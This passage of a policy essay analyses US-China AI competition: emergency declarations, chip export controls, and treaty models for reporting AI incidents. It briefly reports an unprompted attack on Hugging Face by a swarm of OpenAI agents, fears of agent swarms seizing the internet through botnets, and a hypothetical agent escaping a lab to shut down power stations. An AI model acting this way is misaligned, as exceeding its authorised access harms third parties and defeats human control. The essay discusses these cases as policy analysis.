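### What if the race exists anyway?

Supporters of a declaration can answer much of this by saying that China is already trying to win, so American restraint would only help it. Companies in both countries are competing hard. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are already under way. If the Chinese government assumes the worst about the United States, a declaration can't make it much more suspicious.

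This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a declaration would create a race from nothing. But competing to sell chatbots and put AI into factories is different from rushing to build superintelligence before the other side can stop you. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is rushing to build superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to do so comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States. They also doubt that Washington has been racing consistently, since it has allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. They fear that China will start to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

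Chinese leaders may be planning more than they say in public. If they are, a declaration would do less to provoke them, and the case for setting them back would be stronger. If they aren't, a declaration could help cause the race it was meant to win. Telling which is true requires intelligence about Chinese intentions, which a new benchmark score does not provide.

### China after the chip controls

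The American restrictions on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, show how China responds to pressure. China's main state fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014 and about 204 billion in its second in 2019. The third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Chinese purchases of chipmaking machines rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024. Abiri notes that Xi Jinping's call for self-reliance in April 2025 included high-end chips and basic software.

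China also retaliated. In December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its controls, China banned US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

These events fit the idea that restrictions make a rival try harder, but they don't prove it. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The fund had already grown by 47% between its first two rounds, compared with 69% between the second and the third. The earlier increase may also partly reflect American pressure, since Washington had restricted sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei by then. Companies that expected tighter controls stockpiled some of the machines, and many of the machines were for older kinds of chip that the controls did not cover.

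More effort also does not always produce more progress. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A year later, developers had still trained very few models on Huawei's chips. The export controls may therefore have widened the American lead for a few years while giving China a stronger reason to stop depending on American suppliers. In the model's terms, the lead and the enmity both rose, and nobody knows which rose by the larger factor.

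Whether the controls help the United States also depends on when superintelligence arrives, if it does. Suppose they delay Chinese developers by a year now but lead China to build a complete chip industry by 2035. The delay would help the United States if the most dangerous period came in 2028. If that period came in 2038, the United States could no longer slow China down by withholding chips.

The controls needed no declaration, so they are evidence only about the effect of restrictions.

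### Washington in the autumn of 2026

American officials used the language of a race throughout the autumn of 2026, even without a new declaration over Chinese AI. In September, Trump rejected a call for slower progress from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI.

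On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials meant to coordinate the government's AI work and keep the United States in the lead. Clayton had told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. This is a short version of Aschenbrenner's argument that leaves out the pause. A lead can help with defence against cyberattacks even without a pause, but it is much less useful against loss of control of AI if the government has ruled out slowing down to work on the problem.

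The force does have some safety work to do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. It will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing powers. It is supposed to consult infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the government does not present the force as a conventional regulator.

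Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that the United States does not intend to hold back. Cybernews also reports that Trump said on 29 September he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, so a formal declaration might add little to what Chinese officials already believe. It would still matter if it brought new restrictions, or if it committed later presidents to the same position, since emergencies tend to last for decades.

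### Separating the declaration from the rivalry

No case separates the effect of a declaration from that of the rivalry itself. Eisenhower declared no new emergency over Sputnik, but a large missile build-up followed. Biden declared an emergency over Chinese technology in August 2023, but Chinese companies had already been rushing to match ChatGPT for months. Trump declared no emergency over DeepSeek's R1, and American companies still sped up, although Biden's declaration was still in force.

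These cases show that countries can race without a new declaration, but not whether a declaration would have made any of the races faster. To find out, researchers would need two similar rivalries, only one of which had a declaration, or Chinese records of how officials reacted to the 2023 declaration. Such a pair of rivalries is hard to find, and the Chinese government is unlikely to publish those records.

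The most useful comparison available is between the chip controls of 2022 and the declaration of 2023. The controls threatened a supply that Chinese companies could not easily replace, and when the United States tightened them in 2024, China responded with its own export bans. The declaration restricted nobody at first, and China's immediate public response was only a protest and a warning. The two measures differed in many other ways, and China had much more to lose from the controls. But the comparison suggests that Chinese leaders pay more attention to what the United States takes away from them than to whether the president declares an emergency.

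## Can a foreign breakthrough be treated as a shared danger?

Treating a foreign breakthrough as a shared danger means presenting it as a hazard to every country, including the one that made it, instead of as a defeat. A government that does this warns other countries about what the new system can do, offers to help them defend themselves, and asks the developer's government to do the same. Governments have made similar arrangements for nuclear accidents and epidemics. Such arrangements are harder to make for AI because a powerful model is worth a lot to its owner, and because the government giving the warning may have a lead to protect.

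### Two announcements of one breakthrough

Suppose a Chinese company says it will publish the weights of a new model in ten days, and American testers find that the model can break into most hospitals' computers. The president could announce this as a defeat:

> China has overtaken us in cyber weapons. America will not come second. I am ordering every agency to help our companies win back the lead, and China will face consequences for this.

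Or he could announce the same facts as a common danger:

> A model built in China can break into hospital computers here, in China and everywhere else. We are sending hospitals the fixes tonight and will share them with any country that asks. We have asked the Chinese government to help delay the model's release until hospitals have installed the fixes.

After the first speech, the Commerce Department would probably look for more chips to restrict, the Treasury for companies to sanction, and American developers would ask for permits and contracts to build something stronger. Somebody would still warn the hospitals, but nobody would judge the president by how many hospitals had installed the updates. Chinese officials would learn that the model had frightened Washington, which would make it more valuable to them. They would also expect sanctions whatever they did, so they would have little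 reason to ask the company to wait.

The second speech puts the people who can fix hospital software in charge and gives diplomats one specific request with a deadline. China could agree without admitting fault, and its own hospitals would benefit too. The request is fairly realistic, since Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks without such an appeal. If Beijing refused, the hospitals would still be installing the fixes, and the president could still impose sanctions.

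Even the second speech would probably do little good if the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. The speech would also make no sense for a breakthrough like R1, which put no hospitals at risk.

### The treaty after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station that morning. Government experts drafted two treaties in Vienna that summer, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted them on 26 September. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed the one on notification that day.

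The notification treaty works like this:

1. A country has an accident at a nuclear site, and radioactive material that could matter for another country's safety may cross the border.
2. The country immediately tells the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where.
3. It follows up with details such as the likely cause, the amount released, the weather and its own protective measures.
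4. Every member keeps a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour.

The second treaty covers requests for help. Neither treaty requires a country to close a reactor, hand over its designs or accept blame. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons, the subject governments most wanted to keep secret, is voluntary. The experts could also build on non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published on the same problem in 1985.

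The treaty has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and it has worked unevenly. Japan kept the IAEA informed after the Fukushima accident in 2011, although many people complained that details came out slowly. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to harm anyone there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country reported one.

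### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has separate tests for reporting an outbreak and for declaring an emergency over it. Under rules that countries agreed in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, a government that detects an unusual health event asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
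- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO's director-general then consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The director-general can declare an emergency even if the affected country objects. The declaration lets him issue non-binding recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them.

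This formal emergency declaration concerns an event abroad and treats the country where the outbreak began as a participant in the response. But to declare an emergency under IEEPA, the American president has to find a foreign threat to the United States.

The WHO's record is mixed too. Its staff found a public notice about the first COVID-19 cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it the next day, but Chinese officials did not reply until 3 January. The WHO's expert committee was divided when it met later that month, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. Countries also have a reason not to report health threats. When South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant in November 2021, Britain, the United States and many others restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

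The four questions would work badly for AI without changes. R1 was unexpected, it spread abroad because anyone could download it, and it led to device bans and calls for tighter chip controls. It would therefore get a yes on three of the questions, even though it did little visible harm. Unlike the spread of a virus, the spread of a useful program mostly isn't bad in itself, so a version for AI should require evidence of serious harm before considering the other questions.

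### Why a model is not like an accident or a virus

| | Reactor accident | Outbreak | Powerful AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the country want to keep it? | No | Almost never | Yes |
| Can other countries detect it? | Usually, from radiation | Often, once people travel | Not while the developer keeps it private |
| Could a detailed warning help someone cause harm? | Hardly | Occasionally | Often |
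| Who knows first? | The operator | Doctors and laboratories | The developer, usually a private company |

The top row matters most. The Soviet Union lost nothing of value by agreeing to report future accidents like Chernobyl. But a company may earn billions from a model that can find thousands of software flaws, and its government may want to use the model for spying. Reporting the model could lead to sanctions, theft or pressure to give it up.

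Virus samples are sometimes valuable, however, and governments have found a way to share them. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed that laboratories would keep sharing samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, while companies that benefited would set aside vaccines and other supplies for poorer countries. A similar trade for AI might give a country early access to software fixes in return for early warnings.

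The idea of a shared danger fits accidents involving AI better than the models themselves. No company wants its AI agents to break into a hospital's network by mistake, and no government wants to be blamed for it. A treaty modelled on the one adopted after Chernobyl for reporting nuclear accidents could require governments to report such break-ins without asking them to reveal what their best models can do.

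### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments started with a much narrower agreement. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to verify compliance. Each side gave up little, since there was no sign that either wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

In September 2026, a few days before Xi visited Washington, US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for warning each other about incidents. They could not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government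 called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI.

The two texts probably cover the same things. The American name would exclude every incident so far if "super intelligence" were taken literally, but Trump uses the term for AI in general.

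It is less clear what would count as an incident. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American state broadcaster VOA, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more calls, including some about break-ins that did no damage, but it would also give warning before a hospital shut down. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to it.

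Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI talks would cover shared testing methods and a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because officials can refuse a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

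Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough in the talks. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

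This agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but nobody has published its terms. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's wording also varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring at one point to "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target, and at another to a "major military operation", which might not.

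The two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China trails the United States closely enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason not to accept limits now.

### The argument over Amodei's essay

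Two weeks before the September announcement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for international cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said AI should be improved more slowly because it had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

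He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. So far he treats the danger as shared, since a botnet would spread across national borders.

But Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". He also expected his measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

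The Chinese state newspaper replied that such claims risk turning AI safety into a zero-sum contest. One of its experts, Xiang Ligang, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. A separate Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that shutting China out would make losing control of AI more likely, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

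China Daily, another state newspaper, was also hostile but left more room for cooperation. It wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", and that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and the Chinese newspapers speak for a government that wants American chips, so everyone in this exchange had something to gain. Their motives don't settle whether Amodei's two aims are compatible. The Cold War suggests they can be. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the missiles they were aiming at each other. But the Soviets signed after they had caught up, and the agreement let them keep more ICBM launchers than the Americans, 1,618 to 1,054. Under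 Amodei's plan, the United States would ask China to cooperate while moving further ahead.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat may work, but it gives Chinese officials less reason to believe that the danger is shared.

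The wording may also lose Amodei support elsewhere. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter by Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He admits the study was about the public, not political leaders. He accepts that export controls may be sound policy, but would put more emphasis on what each side stands to lose. Bauschard (2026) has a more basic complaint in *The Race to What?*. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei doesn't show how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, or consider how China would react to an overwhelming American lead.

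In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel and again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He is open about wanting the United States to stay ahead, so it is unfair to accuse him of hiding this behind talk of safety. Chinese officials still have good reason to doubt any proposal that would mainly restrict China. The United States could start to earn their trust by following any rule it proposes. For example, if it asks Chinese companies to warn others before publishing a dangerous model, American companies should do so too.

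### Would a rival take advantage?

People who distrust China worry that it would accept American warnings and give nothing back. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains why a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work. This is a serious problem for any plan that requires the United States to slow down, but a warning doesn't require that. A government can help the world's hospitals install updates while its own companies work as fast as before.

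Bessent would rather rely on the American lead in AI. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he calls American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI. Better models help defenders but offer little protection against accidents in American laboratories, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

A bigger worry is that **a warning could help attackers**. In 2017, someone published a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, which had known for years about the Windows flaw the tool exploited. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, attackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and stopped card payments at some Chinese petrol stations. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

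A government can reduce this risk by telling the software's maker about a flaw privately and telling everyone else only when a fix is ready. It doesn't have to share the AI model or the method that found the flaw. Private disclosure is harder with Chinese software, because China has required makers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours since 2021. American officials would have to decide whether to protect a Chinese product's users when doing so would tell Beijing how to attack the product, and sometimes the protection wouldn't be worth that risk.

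Some of the other side's claims are easy to check, while others are almost impossible to verify. Microsoft's engineers can quickly test a flaw that China reports in Windows. But if China promises that no company is secretly training a dangerous model, outsiders can't confirm it without inspections or monitoring equipment that China would have to accept. Satellites and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing.

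The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes using lessons from arms control to design checks that work even when countries distrust each other, and giving an international body the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Governments could first ask their scientists to work out what can be detected, as experts at Geneva did for nuclear tests in 1958. A body with power over American companies is unlikely soon, since Trump opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation".

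### What works without trust

Some measures would make sense even if each government assumed the worst about the other:

- Each government requires its AI companies to report serious incidents within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.
- Each keeps an office that the other can reach at any hour, with technical staff who can act on a warning.
- If an AI system run from one country breaks into computers in the other, the first country tells the second what it knows and how to stop the system.
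- Both report flaws in widely used software to its maker before publishing them.
- Both test downloadable models on their own computers, as the American and British institutes already do, and publish warnings that don't explain how to carry out an attack.

None of this requires either government to slow down, reveal its best models or give up export controls. Reporting an incident is also in the interest of the government that reports it, even if that government wants to win the race. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began shutting down American power stations, and Beijing said nothing, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

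A government could also launch an attack and then call it an accident. But the Americans wouldn't have to trust China's explanation. They could ask for the agent's accounts and the addresses of the servers it was using, shut down any of those servers that were in the United States, and see whether the attack stopped.
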